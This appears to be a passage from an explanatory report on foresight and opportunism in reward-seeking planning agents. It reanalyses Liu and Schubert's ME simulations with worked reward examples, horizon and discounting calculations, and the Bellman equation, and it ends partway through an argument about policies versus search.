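# Foresight and Opportunism in Reward-Seeking Planning Agents

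## What foresight and opportunism mean in a planning agent

A planning agent is a system, usually a computer program, that decides what to do by working out what its possible actions would lead to. Foresight is the ability to take a step that earns nothing, or even leaves the agent worse off, because it opens the way to a larger reward. Opportunism is turning aside from a plan to take a reward that the agent did not know about when it made the plan. People do both. Someone who walks to a shop in the rain to get dinner shows foresight, and if they stop to talk to a friend they run into on the way, they show opportunism.

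Daphne Liu and Lenhart Schubert, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, studied foresight and opportunism together in papers published between 2009 and 2015, using a simulated agent called ME (for Motivated Explorer). Until then, research on planning and research on reward had been largely separate. Planning programs worked towards a goal that a user had set. Programs that pursued reward mostly followed a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action without reasoning about what comes next. In *Incorporating Planning and Reasoning into a Self-Motivated, Communicative Agent* (2009), Liu and Schubert presented their design as a combination of the "purely opportunistic" agent, which responds to the present, and the goal-directed agent, which considers the present only as far as it helps or hinders a future goal.

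### States, rewards, plans and replanning

A state is one way the world could be, including the agent's own condition. David Poole and Alan Mackworth give the example of a thermostat in *Agent Design Space*, part of their textbook on artificial intelligence (third edition, 2023). The thermostat is either off or heating, and the room is cold, comfortable or hot, which makes six states. An action takes the agent from one state to another. A reward is a number that measures how good an action or a state is for the agent, and it is negative when the action or state is bad.

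A reward-seeking agent chooses by the total reward it expects from its actions and from the states they lead to. Liu and Schubert (2015), in *Toward Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, compare these rewards to the pleasure people take in eating or company, and the penalties to the distress of tiredness or injury. An agent of this kind pursues a goal only for what the goal adds to the total. (Some recent writing on trained AI models uses the same phrase for a model that aims at a high score in training, which is a different idea.)

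A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent believes it can carry out from its present state. To find a good plan, the agent needs a model, its own description of what each action requires and changes. In lookahead, the agent tries out sequences of actions in the model before it acts and adds up the rewards along each one. The number of actions it looks ahead is the horizon. Long horizons take much more computation because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With four choices at every step, there are 64 sequences of three actions and more than a million of ten. In their test worlds, Liu and Schubert generally found three to five actions a good compromise between speed and quality of behaviour.

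Horizons also vary a lot among living agents. A dog that hears its owner call turns and runs for a reward that is still some way off. Poole and Mackworth write in *Agent Design Space* that the dog plausibly does not act for anything months away, whereas a person may work hard now for a holiday next year. A greedy agent has the shortest horizon, looking one action ahead and taking the action with the highest immediate reward.

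A plan can go out of date as soon as the agent starts on it. Poole and Mackworth argue in *Planning with Uncertainty*, a later chapter of the textbook, that an agent that does not know everything cannot just fix a sequence of steps in advance, because it does not know what will happen when it acts or what it will observe. One remedy is replanning, in which the agent carries out only the first action or first few actions of its plan, observes its situation, and plans again from the state it has reached. ME replanned whenever an action ended, whether it had succeeded or failed.

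### A snack, a meal and a drink

Suppose an agent is at home, where a snack worth 3 is on offer. It could instead make a trip, which consists of two walks with a reward of −1 each and then a meal worth 10 at a canteen. An agent that eats the snack can no longer make the trip. Halfway along the road there is a drink worth 2. The agent cannot see the drink from home and has no reason to expect it, and taking it requires one extra action. Delay by itself costs nothing here. (Many models discount later rewards, and that would change the sums.)

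The greedy agent compares 3 for the snack with −1 for the first walk. It eats the snack and ends with 3.

An agent with a longer horizon can work backwards from the meal. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. The meal at the canteen gives a reward of 10. The halfway point is one walk from the canteen, so its value is 9. Home is one walk further back, so the trip is worth 8, compared with 3 for the snack. The halfway point has three times the value of the snack, even though the agent knows of no reward there. Medicine has many steps like this. *Planning with Uncertainty* mentions tests that hurt the patient but are useful because of the later actions they make possible.

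The agent's planning horizon determines whether it sets out. With a horizon of two actions, it counts only the two walks, which total −2, so it stays at home with the snack. With a horizon of three, it also counts the meal, so it leaves.

At the halfway point, the agent notices the drink. If it replans there, again over three actions, the two plans worth comparing are to walk and eat, for 9, and to drink, walk and eat, for 11. It chooses the second and ends with 10, because the first walk subtracted 1 from its total. A single-minded agent, which counts only what serves the meal, walks past the drink and ends with 8.

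| Agent | What it does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Eats the snack | 3 |
| Single-minded, with the meal as its goal | Walks, walks, eats the meal | −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 |
| Foresighted, counts every reward and replans | Walks, drinks, walks, eats the meal | −1 + 2 − 1 + 10 = 10 |

Foresight accounts for the gap between 3 and 8, and opportunism for the gap between 8 and 10. An agent can have either ability without the other. The single-minded agent has foresight but lacks opportunism. The greedy agent would show opportunism without foresight if it started at the halfway point. It would take the drink at once, because drinking gives a reward of 2 and walking gives −1. It would then stay there if it could, because the next walk also gives −1 and the meal is beyond its horizon.

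A longer horizon would not have helped the foresighted agent find the drink either. The drink was missing from its model, so a search over a hundred actions from home would have missed it just as a search over three did. In *Combining Self-Motivation with Logical Planning and Inference in a Reward-Seeking Agent* (2010), Liu and Schubert wrote that lookahead enables ME "to exhibit foresight and opportunism in its behavior". This is a little too simple. Lookahead accounts for the foresight and lets the agent weigh a new chance once it has noticed one, but noticing it depends on fresh observation and a new round of planning, as Liu and Schubert recognise when they describe how ME chooses its next step.

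Opportunism therefore depends on how often the agent replans. An agent that counts every reward and has a horizon of three, but carries out two actions before replanning, is already at the canteen when it replans, and it ends with 8. Opportunism also depends on how many kinds of reward the agent counts, since noticing the drink doesn't help an agent that gives drinks no weight.

The horizon still matters once the agent is on the road. If it shrank to two actions at the halfway point, the agent would compare "drink, walk", worth 1, with "walk, eat", worth 9, and skip the drink, because drinking first would put the meal beyond the horizon. When a detour and the rest of the plan don't fit inside the horizon together, the agent treats the detour as though it meant giving up the meal.

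An opportunistic agent does not take every reward it sees. Liu and Schubert describe ME walking from home to school and coming across an unclaimed ten-dollar bill. ME pockets the bill only if doing so is the first step of the course of action with the best total. If the drink in the earlier example had ruled out the meal, the agent would have compared 2 with 9 and walked on.

Reconsidering takes no time or effort in the example, but it would in a richer world. Louise Pryor (1996), in *Opportunity Recognition in Complex Environments*, notes that an agent in an unpredictable world has to take advantage of opportunities, but cannot analyse how every detail bears on its goals and still respond in time. She proposes a filter, in which the agent watches for easily detected features that tend to affect what things can be used for, and uses them to identify possible opportunities. Such an agent will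 presumably miss some chances that a full analysis would have found, so a failure to take the drink could also come from sensibly limiting what it attends to.

### Two kinds of single-mindedness

The word "single-minded" can describe two different kinds of agent. One values a single goal and nothing else. It may replan after every step and still leave the drink, because the drink adds nothing to the total it computes. If extra actions are free, the plans with and without the drink score equally, and this agent walks past the drink only because it breaks ties in favour of the shorter plan.

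The other agent may value the drink at the full 2, but it adopted the plan "walk, walk, eat" at home and does not reconsider it on the road. This report calls it a committed agent and uses "single-minded" only for the agent with one goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intentions as an integral part of an agent's mental state (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). The research that followed uses the term differently. There, "single-minded commitment" means keeping a goal until the agent has achieved it or believes it impossible, so an agent that values several things can also be single-minded in that sense.

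Both agents do the same things on this trip and end with 8, but they would act differently in two variants of the example. If the drink is visible from home, the committed agent includes it in the plan from the start and ends with 10, while the single-minded agent still leaves it. If instead a stall at the halfway point, not visible from home, offers the same meal, a single-minded agent that replans eats there, walks less and ends with 9. The committed agent continues to the canteen and ends with 8.

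The distinction affects how to read Liu and Schubert's comparisons. They made ME pursue one goal by changing the rewards it expected, setting most of those unrelated to the goal to zero, but they let it keep replanning. They call the resulting agent "deluded" because it has to behave as if the goal were far more rewarding than the pleasures it passes up. Since this agent still replans, the comparisons can show what an agent loses by having narrow values, but not what it loses by sticking to a plan.

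### Four explanations of an unrewarded step

An observer who sees the agent leave the snack and start walking can't tell from that first step whether it foresaw the meal, because at least three other explanations fit the same behavior.

The agent may have a learned habit. Suppose it has made the trip many times and keeps a score for each action in each place, which it adjusts after every trip based on the outcome. The score for walking from home eventually settles near 8 and the score for the snack near 3. The agent then only has to pick the action with the higher score. It uses no model and does not represent the meal when it sets out, but its behaviour is as far-sighted as a planning agent's.

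A designer may have placed a reward on the step itself. Liu and Schubert's framework explicitly allows rewards for actions and states that merely tend to "foreshadow good or bad outcomes". With a bonus of 5 for each walk towards the canteen, even the greedy agent sets out, because the first walk now brings 4 and the snack only 3. At the halfway point it prefers the next walk, which again brings 4, to the drink, which brings 2. It then takes the same actions as the single-minded agent while looking only one action ahead, because the designer supplied the foresight through the rewards.

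The step may also be due to chance. An agent that chooses between the snack and the walk with equal probability leaves home on about half of its days. Chance is the easiest explanation to exclude, because such an agent would leave ten days in a row in about one of every thousand ten-day series. Repetition doesn't distinguish the other explanations, because an agent that plans, an agent with a habit and an agent with a bonus for walking all leave home every time.

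More than one explanation can also apply to the same agent. An agent may look one action ahead in its model and then rely on a stored estimate of the value of the state it would reach. If it has learned from experience that the halfway point is worth 9, one step of lookahead gives −1 + 9 = 8 and the agent sets out. Without that estimate, a horizon of one would have led it to stay at home. How much the agent's choice depends on the search and how much on the stored estimate is a more useful question than whether it "really" plans.

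A programmer can read the code of a hand-written agent to see how far it searches and which actions carry rewards of their own. With a rat, a person or a trained neural network, researchers have to infer the mechanism, often by changing something and observing the response. For example, suppose the canteen stops serving the meal and the agent learns of this while still at home. An agent that relies on lookahead eats the snack that day. An agent with a stored score of 8 for walking still sets out, and keeps doing so until enough wasted trips have lowered the score below 3. An agent with a bonus on the walk also sets out, and continues to do so, however many trips are wasted, until somebody removes the bonus.

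## The ME simulations: foresight, random action and a single goal compared

ME is a hand-written agent, and Liu and Schubert published its reward tables and the logs of several runs. The tables and logs are detailed enough to check whether lookahead explains each step that earned nothing. It explains some of these steps but cannot explain many others.

In the 2015 paper, Liu and Schubert object that classical planners, which work only towards a goal set by the user, have "no notion of intrinsically rewarding actions or situations" that they could exploit on the way to the goal. ME takes up a goal such as cooking dinner when it expects a high total reward from it, and drops the goal when it expects more from something else. Such an agent need not be selfish, since a designer can make it find helping rewarding. The University of Rochester's *Notes on Planning*, a handout for a course that used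 the program, gives the example of an agent that computes a high reward for bringing food to a hungry being.

### How ME chooses an action

The designer defines each action by its preconditions, effects, duration and value. To drink in the 2015 world, for example, ME must be thirsty and have something it believes is drinkable. Drinking reduces its thirst to zero and uses up the drink. It takes one unit of time, and its value is four times ME's thirst at the start.

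ME also gains and loses points when its state changes. In the 2010 world, ME lost one point for each unit its tiredness, hunger or thirst rose, and gained one for each unit it fell. Liu and Schubert score each run by its net utility, the sum of the rewards and penalties for all the actions ME took and the states it reached.

To choose an action, ME starts from its present state and lists the actions whose preconditions it believes hold. It works out the state each action would produce, lists the actions possible there, and continues until it reaches its horizon. The designer also sets the branching factor, which is the number of alternatives ME follows at each depth. In the 2015 runs, ME looked three actions ahead and followed at most five alternatives for the first action, four for the second and three for the third, giving up to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences. In the 2010 runs, it looked five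 actions ahead with three alternatives each time, giving up to 3⁵ = 243 sequences.

ME then adds up the rewards from the far end back to the present. Write V(s, k) for the best total it can find from state s with k actions still to consider. V(s, 0) is zero, and for larger k

V(s, k) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + c(s, s′) + V(s′, k − 1) ],

where r is the value of the action, s′ is the state ME expects it to produce, and c is the reward or penalty for the change from s to s′. ME carries out the first action of the best sequence and breaks ties at random. It then records what it can observe and searches again. The reason for searching again after every action, according to University of Rochester's *Overview of Current Gridworld, and What Can Be Done in it*, is that arriving somewhere or getting an answer often brings up facts that change what is best to do next.

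Limiting the branching factor can make foresight less effective. When Liu and Schubert tested the program on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, they kept the best three actions at each depth. If "best" refers to immediate reward, ME's search could discard an action with a low immediate reward before reaching the later rewards it makes possible.

### What ME cannot know

ME starts with a map of its world and full knowledge of its own condition. It does not know what it will find in most places until it goes there or somebody tells it. In the 2015 world, even when ME is nearby, it cannot see what a container holds, what another agent knows, or whether something is edible or drinkable. It can find out by reading a note or by asking a character called the guru.

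ME treats facts it has not established as unknown and assigns them no probabilities. It considers an action only if it believes all the action's preconditions are true, so it never plans to drink juice that is only probably drinkable.

Fire and rain add unexpected events to the simulation. ME plans with one definition of each action, but the simulation runs on another. ME's model assumes that a walk always ends at its destination, while in the simulation the walk proceeds one unit of time at a time and a fire can stop it on the road. ME then plans again from where it is. A fire has a 5% chance of breaking out in each unit of time and a 50% chance of dying down, and rain puts it out. Rain has a 33% chance of starting and a 25% chance of stopping, so it rains a little more than half the time and fires are rare.

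ME cannot anticipate any of this. According to the University of Rochester's guide to the code, only the simulation defines outside events, so no sequence that ME considers includes the outbreak of a fire. Replanning helps ME recover from a fire, but it does not help ME choose in advance the road on which a fire would do less harm.

### The three sets of runs

In the 2009 experiment, ME starts at home, hungry and thirsty. It knows there is drinkable apple juice at home. There is also a pizza at the plaza, but only the guru, who lives in a grove, knows that it is edible. Liu and Schubert first gave ME the single goal of eating the pizza. ME walked to the guru, asked about the pizza, walked home and then to the plaza, and ate it, for a net utility of 66.5 in 18 units of time. In another run, they left all its rewards in place. ME drank the juice, then did the same as before, and scored 80.5,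 also in 18 units.

Liu and Schubert attribute the difference to ME's "seizing the initial opportunity" to drink, but ME knew about the juice before it made any plan. If opportunism means acting on a newly noticed chance, this run contains no clear example of it. In one run each, an agent that valued food and drink collected more than an agent that valued only food.

The 2010 experiment is larger. Liu and Schubert ran the full agent, with all its rewards, ten times for 20 actions each. Its net utility averaged 181.30 and ranged from 101.0 to 217.75. For comparison, they also ran an agent whose only goal was to drink juice. It went to the guru, asked whether the juice was drinkable, and went to drink it, scoring 61.0 in five actions.

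The world of the 2015 paper has five places (home, school, gym, plaza and company) and allows many more actions. ME begins without money and can neither cook nor swim. It can work, take lessons, shop, cook, eat, drink, read, play the piano, ask the guru questions and sleep. Over ten runs of 40 actions, the full agent averaged 1260.85 and never scored below 1204.5. A random agent, which picked any action whose preconditions held, averaged −627.65 over as many runs of the same length, with a best score of −56.0. An agent whose only goal was to eat pasta it had cooked itself averaged 193 in runs of at least 14 actions.

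### The single-minded agent

In 2010, Liu and Schubert made ME single-minded by keeping the value of drinking at 50 and asking at 3, setting every other action to zero, and having ME count only new knowledge and relief from thirst among its changes of state. In 2015, they set eating, taking cooking lessons, buying, cooking and working to 50 each and everything else to zero. They also rewarded states in which ME had gained cooking knowledge, money, ingredients or pasta, or had become less hungry. ME planned with these false values, but Liu and Schubert scored its runs with the true ones.

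The single-minded agent still replanned after every action, so it could have recovered from a fire or switched to a better route, but it placed no value on sleeping, playing the piano or reading.

It is unsurprising that the single-minded agent scored lower, because the score includes the penalty for fatigue and the pleasure of sleep, and this agent had to plan as though both were zero. The comparison can measure the size of the loss, which depends on how many other rewards the designer put into the world and how long each agent had to collect them.

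### Unequal runs

The full agent ran for longer than the single-minded agent in both 2010 and 2015. The single-minded agent stopped when it reached its goal, after 5 actions in 2010 and about 14 in 2015, while the full agent took 20 actions in 2010 and 40 in 2015. In a world full of rewards, an agent will usually have a higher total reward after 40 actions than after 14, whatever it values.

Dividing total reward by the length of the run gives different results. Each figure below for reward per unit of time comes from a single run with a published log. *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011), a preprint of the 2015 paper, gives the logs for that year's world. Each year had its own world and reward scale, so only figures from the same year are comparable.

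| Year and agent | Actions per run | Net utility | Per action | Per unit of time, logged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, full | 6 | 80.5 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| 2009, single-minded | 5 | 66.5 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| 2010, full | 20 | 181.30 (mean) | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 2010, single-minded | 5 | 61.0 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 2015, full | 40 | 1260.85 (mean) | 31.5 | 6.8 |
| 2015, single-minded | at least 14 | 193 (mean) | at most 13.8 | 3.4 |
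| 2015, random | 40 | −627.65 (mean) | −15.7 | no log |

In 2010 the single-minded agent did better than the full agent, both per action and per unit of time, because it drank the juice sooner. The juice was worth a flat 50 points, far more than anything else either agent did in its logged run. The single-minded agent drank it as its fifth action, at time 12, while the full agent drank it as its eleventh, at time 31. By time 12 the single-minded agent had earned 59 points in action rewards, compared with 15 for the full agent, which had eaten a pizza, walked to the plaza and back, and slept.

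Comparing these rates is not quite fair to the full agent, because the single-minded agent's run ends when its average reward is highest. After drinking the juice, the single-minded agent would have had little to do until it was thirsty again, and its average would have fallen. Conditions also differ between the two logs. The walk from home to the plaza takes two units of time in one and three in the other, and ME's thirst when it drinks is 2 in one and 4 in the other. A proper test would start both agents in the same state and stop them at the same time. The 2010 figures do not support Liu and Schubert's conclusion that ME benefits from taking immediate rewards as well as distant ones.

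Liu and Schubert's 2015 figures support it better. The full agent earns 6.5 times as much in total as the single-minded agent, and still earns at least 2.3 times as much per action and about twice as much per unit of time. Part of this advantage, too, comes from the longer run, which gives hunger more time to grow. Cooking is worth seven times ME's hunger and eating four times, so a meal brings 11 points for every point of hunger. The single-minded agent cooked at time 52 with a hunger of 6.5 and earned 71.5 points from the meal. The full agent cooked the same dish at time 122 with a hunger of 21 and earned 231. Growing hungrier also loses points, but Liu and Schubert write that changes of state generally involve only a small number of points.

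That remark is hard to reconcile with the logs. The full agent's 40 actions are worth 533.5 points under the published reward table, but its run scored 1288.0. The other 754.5 presumably came from changes of state. The single-minded run scored 187.0, and its actions account for only 68 of that. More than half of the net utility in each run therefore seems to come from rewards whose sizes the paper mostly omits, so it is impossible to tell from the logs which agent was ahead at a given moment.

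### A random agent is a weak baseline

Ten runs of each agent are enough to show that the full agent and the random agent score very differently. Liu and Schubert admit that this is unlikely to surprise anyone, but point out that in some worlds random behaviour would do as well as any other.

The random agent cannot be used to measure the benefit of foresight, because it ignores immediate rewards as well as future ones. The gap between it and ME therefore combines the benefit of lookahead with the benefit of considering rewards at all. Comparing ME with a greedy agent, which considers only immediate rewards, would show what the second and third levels of lookahead contribute.

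A greedy agent might have done quite well, since 28 of the 40 actions in the full agent's logged run have a positive value of their own. Working brings 10, reading the note 21, and asking the guru a question 5. Testing a greedy agent would have been easy because the designer sets the horizon in a single line of the program.

Liu and Schubert had proposed something similar in 2009. They wanted to show that ME comes closer to the highest attainable utility than a purely opportunistic or purely goal-directed agent does, and they suggested finding that maximum by searching as far ahead as possible. The 2015 results include the goal-directed agent but not the purely opportunistic agent or the maximum.

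### The pasta trip

Liu and Schubert illustrate ME's foresight with a trip to buy pasta. They write that ME may get no reward for walking from home to the plaza, but may foresee buying ingredients there, taking them home, cooking and eating. The log contains this trip, beginning at time 114, when ME's fatigue is 13. A walk is worth 5 minus fatigue, and a purchase is worth 7 minus the price.

| Action | Calculation | Action reward | Running total |
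|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from home to the plaza | 5 − 13 | −8 | −8 |
| Buy ingredients | 7 − 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Walk home | 5 − 14 | −9 | −12 |
| Cook | 7 × 21 | 147 | 135 |
| Eat | 4 × 21 | 84 | 219 |

ME looked only three actions ahead in these runs, so the meal cannot be the reason it left home. From there, its lookahead covered the walk, the purchase and the walk back, which add up to −12 before any rewards for changes of state. Cooking came fourth. The whole trip is worth 219 points, which would have given an agent that looked five actions ahead a very good reason to set out.

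The log does not include the reason. Buying something brings 5 points plus a reward for having a new possession, though Liu and Schubert do not give the size of that reward. ME may also have had no better option. At that level of fatigue, walking in any direction would have lost it 8 points. Sleep would have earned it 52, but ME was probably too hungry to sleep. In the slides for Liu's thesis defence, *Combining Self-Motivation with Planning and Inference in a Self-Motivated Cognitive Agent Framework* (Liu, 2012), ME can sleep only when it is more tired than hungry.

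Once ME is at the plaza with the ingredients, its search does find the meal. The sequence "walk home, cook, eat" is three actions long and worth −9 + 147 + 84 = 222. ME loses 9 points by walking home, but its search has already found the reward that follows. So this trip does involve foresight, although the foresight starts two actions later than in the paper's account.

ME's behaviour shortly before the trip also suggests that it did not have the meal in mind. At time 107 it was at the school, had finished its cooking lessons, had enough money and knew where the ingredients were. It could have taken the road to the plaza, bought the ingredients, walked home, cooked and eaten, earning about 220 points in five actions. Instead, it walked back to the gym it had just left and then returned to the school, losing 12.5 points.

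### Rewards on the intermediate steps

The rest of the log can be checked in the same way. Eleven of the 40 actions have a negative value and so need explaining. Adding the values of the two actions that followed each one gives roughly what ME could have foreseen, though ME may have planned something else and changed course. The sum is positive in three cases. One is the walk home with the ingredients. Another is a walk from the company to the school, which had a value of -1 and led to a question and a lesson. The third is a walk home from school when ME was very tired. ME lost 12.5 points on the walk, then gained 3 by playing the piano and 76 by sleeping. A greedy agent would have had no reason to go home, so this is as good an example of foresight as the pasta.

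The other eight actions are three cooking lessons, four walks between the gym, the school and home, and the walk to the plaza. Lookahead over action rewards explains none of them. They must have led to a rewarded change of state, or else the alternatives were worse.

The cooking lessons matter most, because ME could not have made pasta without them. A cooking lesson is worth 10 minus fatigue. ME took five in a row as it grew more tired, with values of 2.5, 0.5, −1.5, −3.5 and −5.5. It first cooked 17 actions after the last lesson. A search over three actions could not have connected the two, so ME can't have taken the lessons for the sake of the meal. ME also took three swimming lessons but never swam, so any benefit it got from them in this run came from the lessons themselves and the changes of state they brought.

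Liu and Schubert state that they "had to assign positive values" to the steps the single-minded agent must take to eat pasta, because solving a problem of that length is impractical without some guide to the search. The agent took cooking lessons because it believed each one was worth 50 points. It planned only three actions ahead, but these rewards led it along a path that looks like the work of a planner with a 14-action horizon. In the mathematics of unrewarding first steps, adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping.

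Tests on standard planning problems indicate roughly how much the markers contribute. In a delivery puzzle with trucks and an aeroplane, the program solved a 13-step problem while looking only two actions ahead. Liu and Schubert had penalised it in proportion to its estimated distance from the goal, so two actions were enough to tell whether it was getting closer. In the Towers of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, they rewarded every disk in its final place. The program solved the three-disk version in the minimum of 7 moves while looking four actions ahead, and the four-disk version in the minimum of 15 while looking eight ahead.

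The longer horizon increased the program's running time from about 0.3 seconds for three disks to 55 seconds for four. At each step of the four-disk puzzle, the program generated up to 9,840 states in its search, although the puzzle has only 81 different ones.

Another test had no markers. The agent had to find coloured balls on a grid and carry each to the right place. It earned 100 points for picking up a ball and 100 for putting it down correctly, it looked three actions ahead, and walking was worth the same in every direction. With one ball on a grid of nine by nine, it needed 168.5 actions on average. CLG, a planner built for problems with incomplete information, needed 33.7. Liu and Schubert put the extra actions down to meandering. This is what one would expect of an agent that sees no reward within its horizon and has no stored estimate of which squares are better than others. (The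 program did finish one problem on which CLG ran out of time, but there CLG was drawing up a complete plan for every possible observation in advance.)

Answering questions takes up a good part of the papers, but ME needs to look only one action ahead to choose to reply. It earns 10 points for giving an answer and 50 for the state in which the user knows the answer, and it loses 20 for leaving a question open.

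### Whether ME plans to find things out

Asking the guru about the juice looks like a more interesting kind of foresight. ME appears to go out of its way to get information because it will need it for a drink. Liu explains in *Gridworld Framework Manual* (2011) that the agent may foresee walking to the guru, asking about the juice, going to the plaza and drinking.

The rules in the same manual make this doubtful. ME can include drinking in a plan only if it believes that the juice is drinkable, and it doesn't know this before it asks. In its lookahead it can presumably work out that it will know whether the juice is drinkable after asking, but not that the juice is drinkable. The plan would stop at the question, since ME has no way to continue it with "if the answer is yes, drink". A designer could avoid this by writing the asking action so that ME always expects a yes. The manual does not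 give the definition of asking, so the rules alone are not enough to tell.

The run that Liu uses as her example does not support the story either. The agent looked three actions ahead, but from home the drink was the fifth action in the sequence "walk, ask, walk home, walk to the plaza, drink". Even when the agent was standing in front of the guru, the drink was the fourth action. It came within reach of the search only after the guru had answered, when it was the third. A simpler explanation for the visit is that the reward table gave asking 5 points, more than a walk (3 minus fatigue) or a drink (4 at the agent's thirst of 2, not counting the relief itself). The same run ends with three walks back and forth between home and the plaza, which earned only the reward for walking.

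The 2010 runs are a better test because ME looked five actions ahead, enough to cover the whole sequence. After eating a pizza at home, ME could have gone to the guru, asked, returned, gone to the plaza and drunk the juice for 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 50 = 59 points, not counting changes of state. No other option within five actions would have earned nearly as much. Instead, ME went to the plaza, where it could not drink the juice because it did not know it was drinkable, and came home. If it had been able to foresee the drink, it should have gone to the guru first, unless the limit of three alternatives cut that route from its search.

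ME's behavior after hearing the answer is more impressive. It walked home, slept, ate, walked to the plaza and drank. This sequence is worth 61 points and is five actions long, so ME could foresee all of it from the grove. ME fitted in two smaller rewards before the large one, which the agent that walked straight to the canteen in the earlier example could not do. The 3 points for asking are enough to explain the visit to the guru itself.

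Liu and Schubert presented the 2010 work as preliminary. They planned to give ME degrees of uncertainty, which it would need in order to value asking a question that might lead to a drink. They also wanted ME to learn by raising the value of actions that had led to good outcomes and lowering the value of those that had not. A cooking lesson could then have gained some of the value of the meals that followed without the designer assigning it. Finally, they wanted ME to plan hierarchically, first in large units and then in detail. If "make dinner" were one such unit, even a horizon of three could have covered the trip to the plaza.

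## What mathematics shows about unrewarding first steps

Liu and Schubert's published logs show ME taking steps whose rewards lay well beyond its horizon, but they can't show how far ahead an agent needs to look in general. For a small world with known rewards, we can calculate the necessary lookahead exactly. It depends on the later rewards, how heavily the agent discounts them, what else the agent could do, and the information it already has about the states at the end of its lookahead.

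### The Bellman equation

Researchers usually describe such a world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) lists its five parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the rewards, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A state therefore has to record everything that matters for the future, such as whether the agent has already eaten the snack.

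The Bellman equation links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ]

V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that always takes the best action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A state's value is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. ME's lookahead is a version of this calculation with no discounting (γ = 1) and only one possible outcome for each action, and it stops after a few actions.

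Suppose that outcomes are certain, and write a for a costly step and b for any alternative. Taking the costly step is best when

r(a) + γV*(s_a) > r(b) + γV*(s_b) for every b,

where s_a and s_b are the states that the actions lead to. Moving the terms around gives

V*(s_a) − V*(s_b) > [r(b) − r(a)] / γ.

The state after the unrewarding step must be worth enough more than the alternative to make up for the reward the agent gives up now. Dividing by γ raises this requirement slightly because the extra value comes one step later. The condition can hold even if the first step's reward is zero or negative.

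### Two thresholds for the snack

In the snack-and-meal example, without the drink, the first walk costs 1 and the snack pays 3. Nothing follows the snack, so the halfway point has to be worth more than 4/γ. Its value is 10γ − 1, because the agent pays 1 for the second walk and gets the meal one step later. The agent should therefore set out when 10γ − 1 > 4/γ, which is the same as

10γ² − γ − 4 > 0.

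This holds when γ is above about 0.68.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the halfway point | Value of the trip from home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | Snack (3) |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3.2 | Trip |
| 0.9 | 8 | 6.2 | Trip |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | Trip |

The threshold depends on the situation as well as the agent. If there were no snack at home, the trip would be better than staying for any γ above about 0.37, but if the snack were worth 8, no γ below 1 would be high enough.

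With discounting, the trip still requires a horizon of three actions, because its return over two actions is −1 − γ, which is negative for every discount factor γ.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use both ideas to model short-sighted people. In one model, the person has a low discount factor. In the other, the person counts rewards fully for h steps and ignores everything later, so h = 1 gives a greedy agent. These can produce the same choice for different reasons. For example, an agent with γ = 0.6 and an agent with a horizon of two both eat the snack. An experimenter can tell them apart by increasing the value of the meal, because a meal worth 13 would make the first agent leave the house, while the second would stay however good the meal was.

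Chance also affects whether the trip is worthwhile. If the canteen is open with probability q and γ is 0.9, the trip is worth −1.9 + 8.1q, which beats the snack only if q is at least about 0.6. ME could not make this comparison because it had no probabilities.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a world that separates short-sighted from far-sighted agents in the same way. The agent always has two actions. One gives 4 points immediately and returns it to the start. The other moves it along a chain and gives nothing until the sixth step, which gives 1,000 points. The agent had an exact model of this world, so differences in its behaviour could not come from differences in knowledge. It planned ten steps ahead using Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 samples, a method that samples possible futures and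 concentrates on the promising ones.

Lamont and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and ran the agent for 200 time steps. With γ at 0.4 or lower, the agent took the 4 points every time and ended with 792. With γ at 0.6 or higher, it always followed the chain and ended with 33,000, the most it could get. At 0.5, it switched between the two.

Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5 to a small difference between the discounted rewards, which an inexact search could get wrong. The difference is small only relative to the 1,000-point range of the rewards. At this discount factor, collecting 4 points forever is worth 8, while 1,000 points are worth about 31 on the sixth step and about 16 on the seventh. An exact planner would follow the chain every time, so the agent's failure to do so reflects its search method as well as its discount factor, which matters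 when inferring an agent's patience from its choices.

The agent never departed from its previous plan in these runs, because its preferences do not change over time when γ is constant. In another run, Lamont and colleagues used a discount function that weighted distant rewards more heavily as time passed. The agent took the 4 points for about 100 steps, then alternated between taking them and following the chain, and finally only followed the chain. It ended with 15,412 points.

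### Far-sighted choices without a search

When γ = 1, an agent that looks only one action ahead still sets out for the canteen if it already knows the value of the halfway point. If it knows the correct value of every state, it takes the same steps as an agent that searches the whole plan.

This is true in general. Replacing V*(s′) in the Bellman equation by the equation for s′, and repeating this n times, gives (for certain outcomes)

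V*(s) = max over n-step plans of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(sₙ) ].

The left side is the same for every n, so a search over one step and a search over a hundred steps find the same best first actions, provided both use the true values at the end of the search. If outcomes are partly random, the search has to cover plans that depend on what happens, but the result is the same. Watching such an agent in an unchanging world therefore cannot reveal how far ahead it searches.

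This bears on Liu and Schubert's 2009 explanation of why ME was needed. They wrote that agents that follow a policy "can only behave reflexively, rather than reflectively." They argued that the policy depends only on the current state and past experience of that state, and that no reasoning about future actions guides either the policy or the search for it.

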